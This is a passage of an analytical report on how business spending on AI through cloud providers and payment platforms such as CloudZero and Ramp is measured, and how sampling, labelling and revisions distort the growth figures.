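# Business spending on AI through cloud providers: how it is measured, and what its growth says about adoption and the economics of frontier AI

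## How businesses buy AI through cloud providers

Cloud providers rent out computing and software over the internet. The three most relevant to this report are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Businesses use them instead of their own servers and pay monthly for the storage, computing and software they use. Since about 2023, their bills have increasingly included AI. Each provider runs a cloud model service, which is a catalogue of AI models that a customer's software can call. Amazon's is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry and Google's is Vertex AI. The catalogues include the providers' own models and models from AI labs such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

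These services mostly charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. Customers pay for the tokens a model reads (the question and any attached documents) and for those it writes (the answer), which cost more. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs. A 150,000-word report is about 200,000 tokens, so a firm pays roughly 80 cents to have the model read it once. Large bills come from software that sends requests of this size thousands of times a day.

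### Five ways to pay

A cloud model service is one of five ways for a firm to pay for AI, and a popular one. Amazon says over 100,000 customers run Claude on AWS. A firm can also buy directly from the lab through metered direct purchase, paying for the tokens it uses through the lab's application programming interface (API), the connection by which one program calls another. Some of these customers are very large. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that more than 9,000 organisations had each processed over 10 billion tokens through the company's API, and nearly 200 had each processed over a trillion.

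With a subscription, a firm pays a set price per employee for a product such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Microsoft Copilot. In the simplest version, the price doesn't depend on how much the employee uses it.

A firm with enough engineers may rent AI chips from a cloud provider and run a model on them itself. The model is usually open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters. The firm's cloud bill then lists hours of computing but not the model.

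Lastly, businesses can get AI through software they already buy, as when a supplier adds an assistant to its accounting package, with or without a small price increase. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, expected businesses to buy AI most often from their existing software suppliers in 2026. These purchases are the hardest to measure because there may be no separate charge for the AI.

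These routes have started to overlap. In May 2026, AWS opened Claude Platform on AWS to all customers (AWS, 2026). Anthropic runs this service and processes the data outside AWS's systems, but customers sign in with an AWS account and, as TechInformed reported, pay through AWS Marketplace, where AWS sells other companies' products. Spending data are based on who sends the bill, so they count this as a cloud purchase even though Anthropic does the work, as it would in a direct purchase.

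### Why firms choose the cloud route

Anthropic and AWS sell the same Claude models, so the attraction of buying through a cloud provider is mostly that it involves less paperwork. A large company usually cannot send data to a new supplier until its security, legal and purchasing departments have agreed, which can take months. If the company already runs on Azure, much of that work is done. When Microsoft announced the general availability of Claude in Foundry, it argued that most corporate AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data, and seldom over the quality of the model. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Microsoft Foundry* also states that customers keep their existing Azure agreement and need no separate vendor approval. Both companies have a commercial interest in making this case, but the obstacle they describe is common in large organisations.

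Businesses that buy Claude Platform on AWS also get a single AWS invoice and keep their staff's existing permissions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*.

Spending commitments may be the strongest reason to buy AI through a cloud provider. Large customers often promise a provider a minimum sum over several years in return for discounts. Suppose a firm has promised AWS $10 million over three years but is on track to spend $9 million. Buying Claude through AWS would help it make up the difference, but buying directly from Anthropic would not. Anthropic tells customers that Claude Platform purchases count in full towards AWS commitments, and Microsoft offers the equivalent on Azure. AWS treats other companies' software on its Marketplace similarly because, CIO Dive reported, that software also drives use of AWS.

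A firm that moves its Claude use from Anthropic's API to Bedrock to use up a cloud spending commitment raises the AI spending on cloud bills without using any more AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Some of that increase must come from new customers who started on a cloud and some from existing customers who moved, but the percentages alone don't show how much each group contributed.

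### Three sums that news reports run together

"AI cloud spending" can mean what customers spend on AI through clouds, what labs pay clouds for computing, or what clouds spend on building data centres. The first two can involve the same companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade, and that AWS sells Claude to business customers through Bedrock. AWS is therefore both Anthropic's computing supplier and a sales channel through which a customer such as a bank can buy Claude.

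Customer spending through cloud marketplaces, Anthropic's debt for computing and cloud providers' construction spending differ greatly in size. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Customers spent 48% of that, or about $7.8 billion, through cloud marketplaces. Anthropic owed Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, but that figure covers many years (the AWS part runs to April 2036) and isn't directly comparable with half a year's sales. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft planned $495 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). That money is separate from the other two amounts and goes to builders, power suppliers and chipmakers.

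Adding the three sums together can count the same dollar three times. The bank pays AWS for Claude, AWS passes most of the money to Anthropic, Anthropic pays AWS for computing, and AWS buys more chips. This circular spending also makes a cloud provider's "AI revenue" hard to interpret. S&P Global notes that Amazon's own AI chips had reached a revenue run rate of several billion dollars (the latest month or quarter multiplied up to a year), largely because of Anthropic. Such revenue can grow quickly even when ordinary businesses buy nothing extra.

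### Where $100 of Claude ends up in the records

Suppose a firm spends $100 on Claude. Who could find the purchase later depends on the route.

If the firm used Bedrock, the $100 is on its AWS bill, though perhaps not where an analyst would look. Classmethod's *Checking the Billing Classification of Grok 4.6 on Bedrock in Cost Explorer* (2026) found on live accounts that each Claude model had its own entry, such as "Claude Opus 5 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)", with AWS Marketplace as the billing entity. Grok 4.6, a rival model on the same service, was listed under "Amazon Bedrock", with AWS as the billing entity. A search of the bills for exactly "Amazon Bedrock" would therefore find the Grok spending but miss the whole $100.

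Bedrock charges separately for tokens read, tokens written, and text that the service stores or retrieves so that the model doesn't have to process it again. AWS's *Understanding your Amazon Bedrock Cost and Usage Report data* says that leaving out the charges for storing and retrieving text is the most common reason customers' totals don't match their bills. AWS (2026) did not extend its automatic alerts for unusual spending to outside models such as Claude until August 2026.

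If the firm bought from Anthropic's API, its payment to Anthropic appears in its card or invoice records, not on its cloud bill. If it bought a coding tool that runs on Claude, it paid the toolmaker, and its books may not mention Claude. The toolmaker then pays for the Claude use, which the table assumes costs an invented $70 of the $100.

| Record | Bought through Bedrock | Bought from Anthropic's API | Bought inside a coding tool |
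|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's cloud bill | $100, under the name of the Claude model | Nothing | Nothing |
| The firm's card and invoice payments | Part of a larger payment to AWS | $100 to Anthropic | $100 to the toolmaker |
| Anthropic's revenue | $100, as a cloud marketplace sale | $100, as a direct sale | $70, from the toolmaker |
| The toolmaker's own bills | Nothing | Nothing | $70, to Anthropic or to a cloud provider |

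In the last column, a tracker with records from both the firm and the toolmaker could add the firm's $100 to the toolmaker's $70 and count $170 of AI spending, although the firm at the end of the chain paid only $100. Token records measure usage in tokens instead of dollars. At the Opus 5.5 prices above, $100 buys 25 million input tokens or 5 million output tokens, and the toolmaker's $70 buys 30% fewer.

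Anthropic's revenue under Bedrock also depends on its choice to book the customer's whole payment as revenue (gross booking) rather than what remains after the reseller's cut (net booking). It records the cut as a sales and marketing cost. That cut averaged about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), an account of the prospectus that draws on Reuters.

### Spending tiers and starting cohorts

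People who track AI spending usually sort firms into groups, and the sorting method can create a false appearance of growth. A spending tier ranks firms by what they spend now, so the top 1% in June and the top 1% in July may be different firms. A starting cohort is a group of firms that began buying AI at the same time, and its members stay the same from then on.

In a small hypothetical tracker, the top tier is just the highest-spending firm. In January the tracker has bills from two firms that have just started buying AI: Ash, which spends $100,000 a month, and Birch, which spends $40,000. In February it gains access to the bills of Cedar, which has been spending $300,000 a month for a year. Measured top-tier spending triples from $100,000 to $300,000, although no firm has increased its spending. The total for the January cohort, Ash and Birch, stays at $140,000, which correctly shows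 no growth.

The usual fix is a same-store panel, which compares only firms present in both periods, so the top tier's figure cannot rise unless some firm's spending rises. The figure can still mislead, because the top tier may contain different firms each month. Suppose that in March Ash's spending jumps to $330,000, Birch's stays the same, and Cedar, the top spender in February, cuts its spending by five sixths to $50,000. The top tier's figure rises 10%, but it would be false to report that the heaviest AI spenders raised their spending by 10%, since February's heaviest spender cut back. The three firms' total spending also falls, from $440,000 to $420,000.

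Cohort figures can also be misleading. New customers' spending starts near zero, so their early growth rates are a poor guide to those of mature customers. And if a tracker drops firms that stop buying, the cohort's spending looks stronger than it was.

### Why totals for 2025 differ fortyfold

The definition of "AI spending" matters even more than the sorting of firms. Published totals for 2025 run from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion.

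The lowest estimate, $37 billion, comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) combines a survey of 495 US decision-makers with a model of sellers' revenue. The estimate covers only generative AI, which produces text, code or images. It consists of $19 billion for applications, $12.5 billion for access to models through APIs, $4 billion for training infrastructure and $1.5 billion for tools that manage data around the models. It excludes chips, AI features inside existing software, and the running of models on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. That wording leaves it unclear whether the total includes the $100 of Claude on Bedrock, which is both access to a model and the running of a model on AWS.

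Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, added up the AI revenue that sellers worldwide had disclosed and got a total of $100 billion to $135 billion. He excluded chip sales and tried to remove revenue counted by both clouds and labs. For instance, he assumed that about $7 billion of AWS's $15 billion AI run rate was Claude use that Anthropic also counted. His total overstates business spending in 2025 because it uses run rates from as late as early 2026 and includes all of OpenAI's revenue, even consumer subscriptions.

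The market research firm IDC forecast $307 billion in AI spending. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024) counts AI-enabled applications, infrastructure, and related IT and business services, including consultants' fees. It also includes older forms of AI, such as software that predicts demand or detects fraud. IDC's *Predictions 2025* attributes only $69.1 billion of the $307 billion to generative AI.

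The largest figure is $1.478 trillion, from Gartner (2025). Its biggest item is smartphones with generative AI features, at $298 billion. Dubach points out that Gartner counts these phones at their full retail price, whether or not the buyer cared about the AI. AI-capable PCs add $90 billion, and servers, chips, software and services make up nearly all the rest. Generative AI models account for $14.2 billion, less than 1% of the total.

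Different firms can use the same term to mean very different things. Gartner's March 2025 forecast for "generative AI" spending in 2025 was $644 billion, more than nine times IDC's figure. Firms also revise their totals. In January 2026, Gartner revised its figure for all AI spending in 2025 to $1.757 trillion, and the change was more than seven times Menlo's estimate for its entire market.

Estimates of what buyers paid for models are close. Tully and colleagues put spending on model APIs at $12.5 billion. Gartner's comparable figures are $14.2 billion, $15.5 billion in its May 2026 forecast, and $13 billion in its July 2026 forecast for general and specialised generative models together. These estimates don't cover exactly the same spending, so some of the agreement may be luck. Still, most of the fortyfold gap comes from phones, servers, chips and services, and very little from disagreement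 about what customers pay to use models.

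## What customers' cloud bills show

A large firm's monthly cloud bill can run to millions of lines, each with a service, a quantity and a price. Many firms hire a cost-management company to make sense of it. The company's software reads the firm's billing records and labels each line so managers can see which product or team caused each cost. A company with hundreds of such customers can also track AI spending across all of them. It adds up the AI lines on each firm's bill, removes anything that identifies the firm, and pools the results. CloudZero publishes figures of this kind every month. Vantage, a competitor, draws on tens of thousands of connected accounts at more than 20 cloud providers, according to its *Q2 2025 Cloud Cost Report* (2025).

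Unlike surveys, bills don't depend on anyone remembering or guessing what the firm spent. They are less reliable for identifying AI spending, because that depends on how charges are labeled. CloudZero's *Cloud Economics Pulse* (2026) counts dedicated services such as Bedrock, Vertex AI and SageMaker (Amazon's service for building and training models) as AI, along with charges from the labs' own APIs. The "cloud bill" in these figures includes software suppliers such as Snowflake and Datadog and direct purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as charges from AWS, Azure and Google. CloudZero's *AI Economics Pulse* (2026) puts AI at 6.67% of all the spending it tracked in May 2026, and direct payments to those two labs at 1.1%. Roughly a sixth of the identifiable AI spending therefore did not go through the cloud providers.

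### A year of growth in 428 firms

CloudZero (2026) bases its August 2026 figures on a same-store panel of 428 customers. A firm is included in a month only if it has been a customer for at least 90 days and CloudZero has its bills for at least 95% of the days in that month and in the month before. CloudZero withholds any figure based on fewer than 30 firms.

The table gives the AI share of the cloud bill at three points in the panel, then the percentage of firms above each of four thresholds. The last column shows the median firm's growth in AI spending over the previous month.

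| Month | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Firms at 1% or more | At 5% or more | At 10% or more | At 25% or more | Median monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 0.09% | 0.66% | 2.65% | 44.1% | 12.1% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| December 2025 | 0.01% | 0.74% | 2.55% | 45.9% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| March 2026 | 0.07% | 1.42% | 5.61% | 54.9% | 28.2% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 21.2% |
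| May 2026 | 0.10% | 2.08% | 7.68% | 61.9% | 33.8% | 19.7% | 5.6% | 10.8% |
| July 2026 | 0.11% | 2.61% | 9.63% | 62.5% | 39.6% | 23.9% | 9.1% | 13.3% |

The median share of cloud spending that went to AI rose about fourfold in eleven months, with nearly all of the rise coming after December. For a firm that spends $10 million a year on cloud services, that means an increase from $66,000 to $261,000 for AI, which is still a small part of the bill.

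The gap between firms also widened. At the 75th percentile, AI's share of the bill rose from under 3% to almost 10%. At the 25th percentile it stayed at about 0.1%, so at least a quarter of the panel had almost no identifiable AI on its bills even in July 2026. Some of these firms may use no AI, while others may buy it by subscription or inside other software, which their cloud bills would not show as AI spending.

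Since May, the growth has come almost entirely from firms that were already spending. The percentage of firms putting 1% or more of their cloud spending into AI barely moved between May and July, from 61.9% to 62.5%, while the percentage putting in 25% or more went from 5.6% to 9.1%, or about 39 firms. CloudZero describes the entry tier as "broadening", which is true of the year as a whole but hardly of the last two months. Bills are best suited to measuring how heavily a firm spends on AI, because they list that spending alongside its other cloud spending.

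### Was growth still speeding up in July?

CloudZero's tables show that AI spending was still growing fast, but they don't support its claim that spending is "still accelerating". Median monthly growth was 13.3% in both June and July, a pace that would double a firm's AI spending in under six months. Growth in AI's median share of the bill slowed from 20% in May to 14% in June and 10% in July.

The monthly growth rates are also noisier than they look, partly because months differ in length. Growth jumps from 4.1% in February to 21.2% in March, but March has three more days, so a firm that used the same amount of AI every day would pay about 11% more in March. CloudZero doesn't mention adjusting for this in its notes on method. If AI charges build up evenly by the day, the median growth in daily spending was about 15% in February and 9% in March, and the March spike disappears. The same adjustment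 turns the two equal figures for June and July into roughly 17% and 10%. Together with 7% in May, these rates vary too much to prove a slowdown, but they don't show acceleration either.

Firms also varied widely around the median. In July alone, a quarter of the panel raised AI spending by 41% or more, and another quarter cut it by 3.9% or more.

CloudZero benefits from the more dramatic reading, since firms that fear runaway AI bills are its likely customers. It acknowledges this in its June edition: "We sell the fix." July was also the last month before some of the heaviest spenders cut back. Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1% of AI spenders on Ramp, a corporate spending platform, reduced their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

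### Fourfold or 2.3-fold

The median firm's AI spending grew by 4.9% in September 2025 and 5.0% in October. Compounding the eleven monthly rates from September through July 2026 implies 2.3-fold growth over the whole period, but the median share of the bill spent on AI rose fourfold over the same months.

Cloud bills were generally growing, which widens the gap. Spending on cloud infrastructure rose 43% in a year, to $143 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by CIO Dive (2026). A firm whose AI share rose from 0.66% to 2.61% while its total bill grew by 43% would have raised its AI spending 5.7-fold. A shrinking bill could have closed the gap, because AI's share rises when the rest of the bill falls.

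This is mostly because medians don't compound. For example, three firms might each spend $100 a month on AI, with a different firm doubling its spending in each of the next three months while the other two stay flat. Median growth is zero every month, so the compounded figure is also zero, yet all three firms now spend $200. Real AI spending probably follows a similar pattern, staying flat for a while and then jumping when a firm launches a new feature or gives its engineers a coding tool. Only a minority of firms jump in any one month, so the median doesn't reflect their growth.

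Changes in the panel's membership may also contribute to the gap. CloudZero's rules ensure that each month's growth compares the same firms across two neighbouring months, but the firms in the panel in July 2026 may not be the ones that were there in August 2025. In January 2026 the median share jumped from 0.74% to 1.01%, a rise of more than a third, although the median firm's AI spending grew by only 3.8%. In CloudZero's older series, which covers all its customers, the share rose only from 0.57% to 0.61% that month. A batch of AI-heavy firms that qualified for the panel in January would produce this mismatch, though CloudZero doesn't say whether that happened. January alone accounts for about half of the gap between fourfold and 2.3-fold.

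Neither number measures the typical firm's growth over the year. To measure that, CloudZero would need to calculate growth from August 2025 to July 2026 for each firm present in both months, and publish the median.

### Median, average and total-weighted shares

The March edition of CloudZero's *Cloud Economics Pulse* (2026) gives three different AI shares for February 2026, all from the same bills: 4.01%, 3.32% and 0.83%.

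Suppose three firms have monthly cloud bills of $10 million, $1 million and $1 million, and spend 6%, 1% and 0.5% of them on AI. The median share is 1%, the middle of the three percentages. The average share is their sum divided by three, or 2.5%. The total-weighted share is all the AI spending ($615,000) divided by all the cloud spending ($12 million), or 5.1%.

CloudZero's February figures follow the same order for the same reasons. The average is four times the median because a minority of firms spend a very large share of their cloud bills on AI. The total-weighted share is higher still because, as CloudZero points out, firms with the biggest cloud bills tend to spend a larger share of them on AI.

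The choice of measure changes the growth rate as well as the level. In the June edition's tables, the total-weighted share rose about 4.2-fold between May 2025 and May 2026, the average about 3.1-fold, and the median 7.4-fold. The median is more useful for judging how quickly AI is spreading to ordinary firms. The total-weighted share is a better guide to the labs' sales because it gives more weight to customers that spend more.

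CloudZero's April edition reports that the ratio of the average to the median fell from 8.56 in January 2025 to 3.72 in March 2026, and concludes that the middle of the market is catching up with the heavy users. That is true in proportion, and the ratio was below three by May. But the gap between the average and the median widened from 1.4 percentage points in January 2025 to 3.5 in May 2026.

CloudZero uses "average" for two different measures, which can mislead readers who compare editions. The January edition's "average" of 2.5% for December 2025 is the total-weighted share, while the February edition's "average" of 2.67% for January counts every firm equally. Comparing them suggests a rise of 0.17 points in January, but the total-weighted share rose 0.26 points, from 2.50% to 2.76%. The May edition's "average" of 5.86% for April is again the total-weighted share, and the average across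 firms was 4.34%.

### Changes of method

CloudZero's June 2026 edition puts the median AI share for August 2025 at 0.36%, but the August edition puts the same month's share at 0.66%.

The main known difference between the June and August series is which firms they include. The June series covers CloudZero's whole customer base, with no stated requirement for complete records, while the August series leaves out new customers and customers with gaps in their bills. If those firms haven't connected all their accounts, some of their AI spending is missing, and dropping them raises the median. This is the likeliest explanation, but CloudZero doesn't confirm it and may also have changed which charges it counts as AI. Weighting isn't the cause, because both series are medians that count each firm once.

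The older series also grew faster. Its median rose nearly fivefold between August 2025 and May 2026, from 0.36% to 1.78%, while the panel's median rose just over threefold, from 0.66% to 2.08%. Part of the older series' growth may have come from customers joining CloudZero or connecting more of their accounts. CloudZero's customer base was probably changing fast. Asplund (2026), in *CloudZero at $42M ARR growing 757% YoY*, estimates that the company's annual recurring revenue grew more than eightfold in the year to March 2026.

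Splicing the two series together makes growth look faster than it was, because the new panel's median for April was 1.74%, compared with 1.32% in the old series. In its May edition, CloudZero expected the median to double from 1.32% to around 2.5% within a year. The new panel's median passed 2.5% in July, but this doesn't mean the forecast was met nine months early, because that median had risen by half since April rather than doubled.

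An earlier revision was larger. The first edition of CloudZero's *Cloud Economics Pulse* (2025) reported that AI spending had cooled slightly, with AI's average share falling from 6.5% in September 2025 to 5.1% in October. A month later, CloudZero excluded a small number of unusually large customer environments and moved some services between categories, which cut October's share by almost two thirds, to 1.83%. These changes also turned the fall into a rise, with the total-weighted share increasing between September and October in the June 2026 tables. The median hardly changed, from "nearly 0.5%" for October in the first edition to 0.42% in the June 2026 tables, which is a good reason to prefer it.

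Figures for individual suppliers are the least reliable. CloudZero's May 2026 edition reports that OpenAI's share of total spending fell from 0.86% in February to 0.59% in April, which CloudZero interpreted as a sign that firms were moving to other labs. The June edition gives OpenAI's April share as 0.85%, leaving almost no fall. Anthropic's share for March doubled between editions, from 0.10% to 0.21%. Late or relabelled bills could explain both changes. CloudZero now promises not to revise a month's figures after publishing them, which makes the series easier to follow but leaves any such errors uncorrected.

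### Which models smaller firms pay for

CloudZero's panel measures how much firms spend on AI but is a poor guide to whose models they buy. YipitData, which sells spending data to investors and companies, examines that question in *The AI Cost-Cutting Narrative Is Loud* (July 2026). It covers nearly 3,000 small and mid-sized customers of AWS and Google Cloud. YipitData calls these customers tech-focused firms, and their spending totals about $3 billion, an average of about $1 million each.

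YipitData examined whether cost-conscious firms were moving to open-weight models. A move seemed plausible because large companies had complained in public about their AI bills, and the Chinese lab Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model reported to rival Anthropic's Fable at a lower price. YipitData reasoned that smaller technology firms would switch first, because they watch costs and can change suppliers quickly. It found no such shift. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's models dominated the spending, and Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and other open-weight models were "a rounding error" in comparison.

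That is useful evidence that smaller firms had not stopped paying for frontier models, but much weaker evidence that they weren't using open-weight ones. YipitData publishes no percentages and does not explain how it matched charges to models. Its figures would also exclude open-weight models that firms run on rented chips, buy directly from Moonshot or reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. YipitData notes that cheap Chinese models had been gaining share on OpenRouter.

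Low prices reduce the figure further. If an open-weight model costs a tenth as much per token as the firm's other models and handles 30% of its tokens, it accounts for only about 4% of the firm's spending on models. Kimi K3 was also very new, and a firm has to test a new model before putting it into a working product, so a switch prompted by K3 would barely have shown up in its bills by July.

The choice of clouds also affects which AI companies appear to lead. Google sells Gemini, and AWS is a major channel for Claude. Azure, a major channel for OpenAI's models, isn't in this panel, so the result can't show how OpenAI was doing. YipitData does have Azure data. It says its full dataset covers more than $20 billion of cloud spending a year, including over 9% of all spending on AWS, 6% on Azure and about 4% on Google Cloud. A breakdown by model across all three would be far more informative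 than the July report, but YipitData sells that kind of detail.

### What the labels leave out

CloudZero calls its AI share a minimum, which is fair for the level of spending. Its AI category excludes the storage that holds training data, the databases that AI features search, and the network traffic to and from models. It also misses AI bundled into office software, which CloudZero notes is invoiced as "Workspace" or "Office". Rented chips can be a much bigger omission. General computing made up 46% of all the spending CloudZero tracked in May 2026. If a tenth of that went on training or running models, AI's true share was about 11%, not 6.67%. The labels don't show whether a tenth is too high or too low.

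Missing labels can distort the growth of measured AI spending as well as its level, though CloudZero advises readers to rely on the monthly increase because the level is too low. A firm might spend $50,000 a month on rented chips to run its own model and $10,000 on Bedrock. If it moves the first job to Bedrock at the same cost, its labelled AI spending rises from $10,000 to $60,000 even though it uses no more AI. Better labelling can also raise measured spending without any increase in use. Anthropic's direct sales were at or near zero in CloudZero's data until autumn 2025, and CloudZero says they appeared later partly because attribution improved.

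AI growth can also appear under other labels. AWS Marketplace grew from 1.79% of tracked spending in May 2025 to 4.67% a year later. CloudZero attributes the increase to firms buying more of their outside software through AWS. That may be part of the reason, but Classmethod checked live accounts and found that AWS bills Claude on Bedrock through Marketplace, so some of the growth could be spending on Claude.

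Neither panel includes companies that don't pay for cost tracking, and a company has little reason to pay for it unless its cloud bill is large and hard to read. The panels therefore lean towards software companies. AWS took 67% of the spending CloudZero tracked in May 2026 and Azure only 9%, so its figures mainly describe AWS customers. A law firm whose only AI is 50 ChatGPT subscriptions would not appear in either panel, because it pays for them by card or invoice rather than through a cloud bill.

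## What card and invoice payments show

The law firm with 50 ChatGPT subscriptions would show up in the records of the company that handles its payments. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and runs software for paying invoices, handles payments for more than 85,000 American businesses. It has published an AI Index since 2025, at first to track how many firms pay for AI. In June 2026 it added spending per employee, and the new figures soon showed a slowdown among the heaviest spenders.

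### From receipts to spending per employee

Ramp holds an itemised receipt or bill for every payment and says that invoices make up most of its payment volume. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), its software identifies AI purchases from the seller's name and the description on each line. According to TechInformed, AI spending covers subscriptions to chatbots and coding tools, tokens bought through APIs, and rented AI chips and related infrastructure.

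Ramp then adds up what each firm paid for AI that month by card, invoice and bank transfer, and divides the total by the firm's number of employees. It leaves out firms that paid nothing, ranks the rest, and publishes the median for all paying firms, the median within the top 10% and the median within the top 1%.

A firm with 50 employees that puts $1,000 of chatbot subscriptions on a card and pays Anthropic $4,000 by invoice for API use spends $100 per employee. That is well above the $16.32 per employee that the median paying firm spent in October 2026, but far below the $801 that the median firm in the top 10% spent.

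Because Ramp ranks firms by spending per employee, a ten-person start-up that pays $100,000 a month ($10,000 each) ranks far above a 20,000-person bank that pays $10 million ($500 each). About 57% of Ramp's firms, or roughly 48,000, paid for AI in October, so the top 1% has about 480 members. The published figure for that tier is the median, which is what the firm in the middle of the 480 spends, so it wouldn't change if the ten biggest spenders doubled their budgets.

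Annual contracts may distort Ramp's monthly figures. Ramp counts the payments it observes in a month and doesn't mention spreading yearly payments over twelve months. If it doesn't, a 100-person firm that pays $600,000 for AI every January would look like a heavy spender that month, at $6,000 per employee, and like a firm with no AI for the rest of the year.

### Does AI on an AWS invoice count?

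Ramp's method notes don't address AI bought through AWS, Google or Microsoft. Ramp could count it, since its software reads individual lines and an itemised AWS invoice may name Bedrock or a Claude model. But a receipt for a cloud bill may show only a total, in which case Ramp couldn't identify the AI spending.

Ramp seems to miss much of this spending. Its separate index of all business spending treats AI and cloud computing as different categories, so a payment to AWS may well be counted entirely as cloud computing. In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), Ramp counted heavy users' AI suppliers using "a fairly narrow definition" of an AI vendor, which covered mainly the large model makers, AI infrastructure companies and some specialised suppliers.

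If Ramp does miss cloud purchases, a firm that moves its Claude use from Anthropic's API to Bedrock would appear to have cut its AI spending. The omission could be large, since cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue has grown to almost half. Ramp's growth figures would then be too low, especially for big companies with cloud commitments to use up.

Ramp also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. But it counts rented AI chips, at least those from specialist suppliers, while CloudZero's AI share mostly leaves out chip rentals.

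### Payments and token records

A card payment to Anthropic doesn't show which model the firm used. Ramp gets its figures on token volumes, token prices and individual models from a separate product, Token Spend Management, which imports usage and billing data from a customer's accounts with AI suppliers.

The token records cover a subset of Ramp's customers. Ramp warns that these firms don't represent its total AI spending, although it describes the results as "directionally similar". Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes them as somewhat more technical than the firms in the main index.

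Ramp uses "AI spend" for both kinds of figure, so they are easy to confuse. Its figures for spending per employee come from payments, while its figures for growth in spending on OpenAI or Anthropic usually come from token records. Ramp often reports both in the same article, and they can move in opposite directions, as they did in November 2026.

### Who is in the top 1%

The firms in each of Ramp's spending tiers, which it calls "cohorts", almost certainly change every month. Ramp defines the top 1% as a share of the firms paying for AI and identifies those firms from each month's transactions, though its notes don't say explicitly that the membership changes. A rise in the top-1% figure therefore doesn't show that any particular firm raised its budget.

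The pool of firms is also changing. Ramp (2025) built the first edition of the index from over 30,000 businesses, and the number had passed 50,000 by spring 2026, 70,000 by June and 85,000 by the autumn. Well-funded AI start-ups among the new firms would raise the top tier's figure, and dentists and builders would lower the median.

Ramp deals with this problem in its index of all business spending. It uses a same-store panel, along with statistical models that remove the rise in payments while a new customer is moving its business to Ramp and the decline as a customer leaves. Ramp then caps the influence of each size group. The method notes for the AI Index describe none of these steps.

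### Spending per employee through 2026

The table gives the top-1%, top-10% and median figures by both month of spending and publication date, because Ramp has revised its figures heavily. Dashes mark figures that Ramp did not give alongside the others. Ramp didn't name the month covered by the figures it published in June, but May is the most likely.

| Month of spending | Published | Top 1% | Top 10% | Median firm |
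|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably May | June | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| July | August | $7,400 | $650 | $11.95 |
| July | September | $7,976 | – | – |
| July | By early November | $9,873 | – | – |
| August | September | $7,205 | – | – |
| August | By early November | $8,568 | $740 | $14.74 |
| September | By early November | $9,568 | $813 | $15.70 |
| October | November | $10,199 | $801 | $16.32 |

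At October's monthly rates, a 100-person firm in the middle of the top 1% would pay about $1 million. A median firm of the same size would pay $1,632, enough for 65 subscriptions at $25 each.

Nearly all of the top tier's growth in 2026 came before August. Its spending per employee tripled between January and October, according to *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Ramp's data. That would put January's figure at about $3,400, and growth from there to July's $9,873 at about 19% a month. Spending per employee then fell 13% in August and recovered in September and October, ending only 3% above July's level.

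In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, offered the "innocuous explanation" that spending fell in August because many engineers take their holidays then. He gave more weight to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic and to firms making cheaper models the default for their staff. The 12% rebound in September suggests that holidays played a part, but they can't explain why spending in October was barely higher than in July.

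Spending followed a different course at the top 10% and the median firm, rising at both in September. In October it was roughly flat at the top 10% and rose by almost a dollar per employee at the median firm. That increase matters little for total sales. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) calculates that it takes about 600 median firms to match the spending of one top-1% firm of the same size.

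### Why July's figure rose by a third

Ramp first put July's top-1% figure at about $7,400. A month later it raised the figure to $7,976 because more July transactions had entered its data. Such revisions are normal for payment records, since firms often receive or pay July invoices in August or later. By early November the figure had reached $9,873, but SaaStr, which reports the new number, doesn't give a reason for the change.

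Late invoices don't explain the second increase well. Fewer of them should arrive as time passes, but the second revision added 24%, compared with 8% for the first.

The other tiers also suggest a different cause. The median firm spent $11.95 per employee in July, as first published, and $14.74 in August, as published in the autumn. A 23% jump in one month would be strange for a figure that had moved 5% between the June and August letters. A firm that spends $12 per employee is probably paying mostly for subscriptions, and card charges for those don't turn up months late. The top-1% figure also stayed at a similar multiple of the median, about 620 times in the original July figures and about 610 times in September's. If Ramp had raised only the top figure for July, that month's ratio would be above 800.

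All this would fit a change that raised every tier by a similar proportion, such as a broader definition of AI spending or lower employee counts. New customers may have contributed too. This explanation is inferred from the published numbers and could be wrong, but it fits them better than late invoices do.

Ramp has continued to make small revisions to its figures. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the top-1% figure rose 9% in October and the median rose 93 cents. Those increases imply September figures of about $9,360 and $15.39, each around 2% below what Ramp had published a few weeks earlier.

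Comparing figures from different editions can reverse the conclusion. Spending appears to grow by 29% from July's original $7,400 to September's $9,568, but it fell by 3% when measured from the revised July figure.

### The November fall

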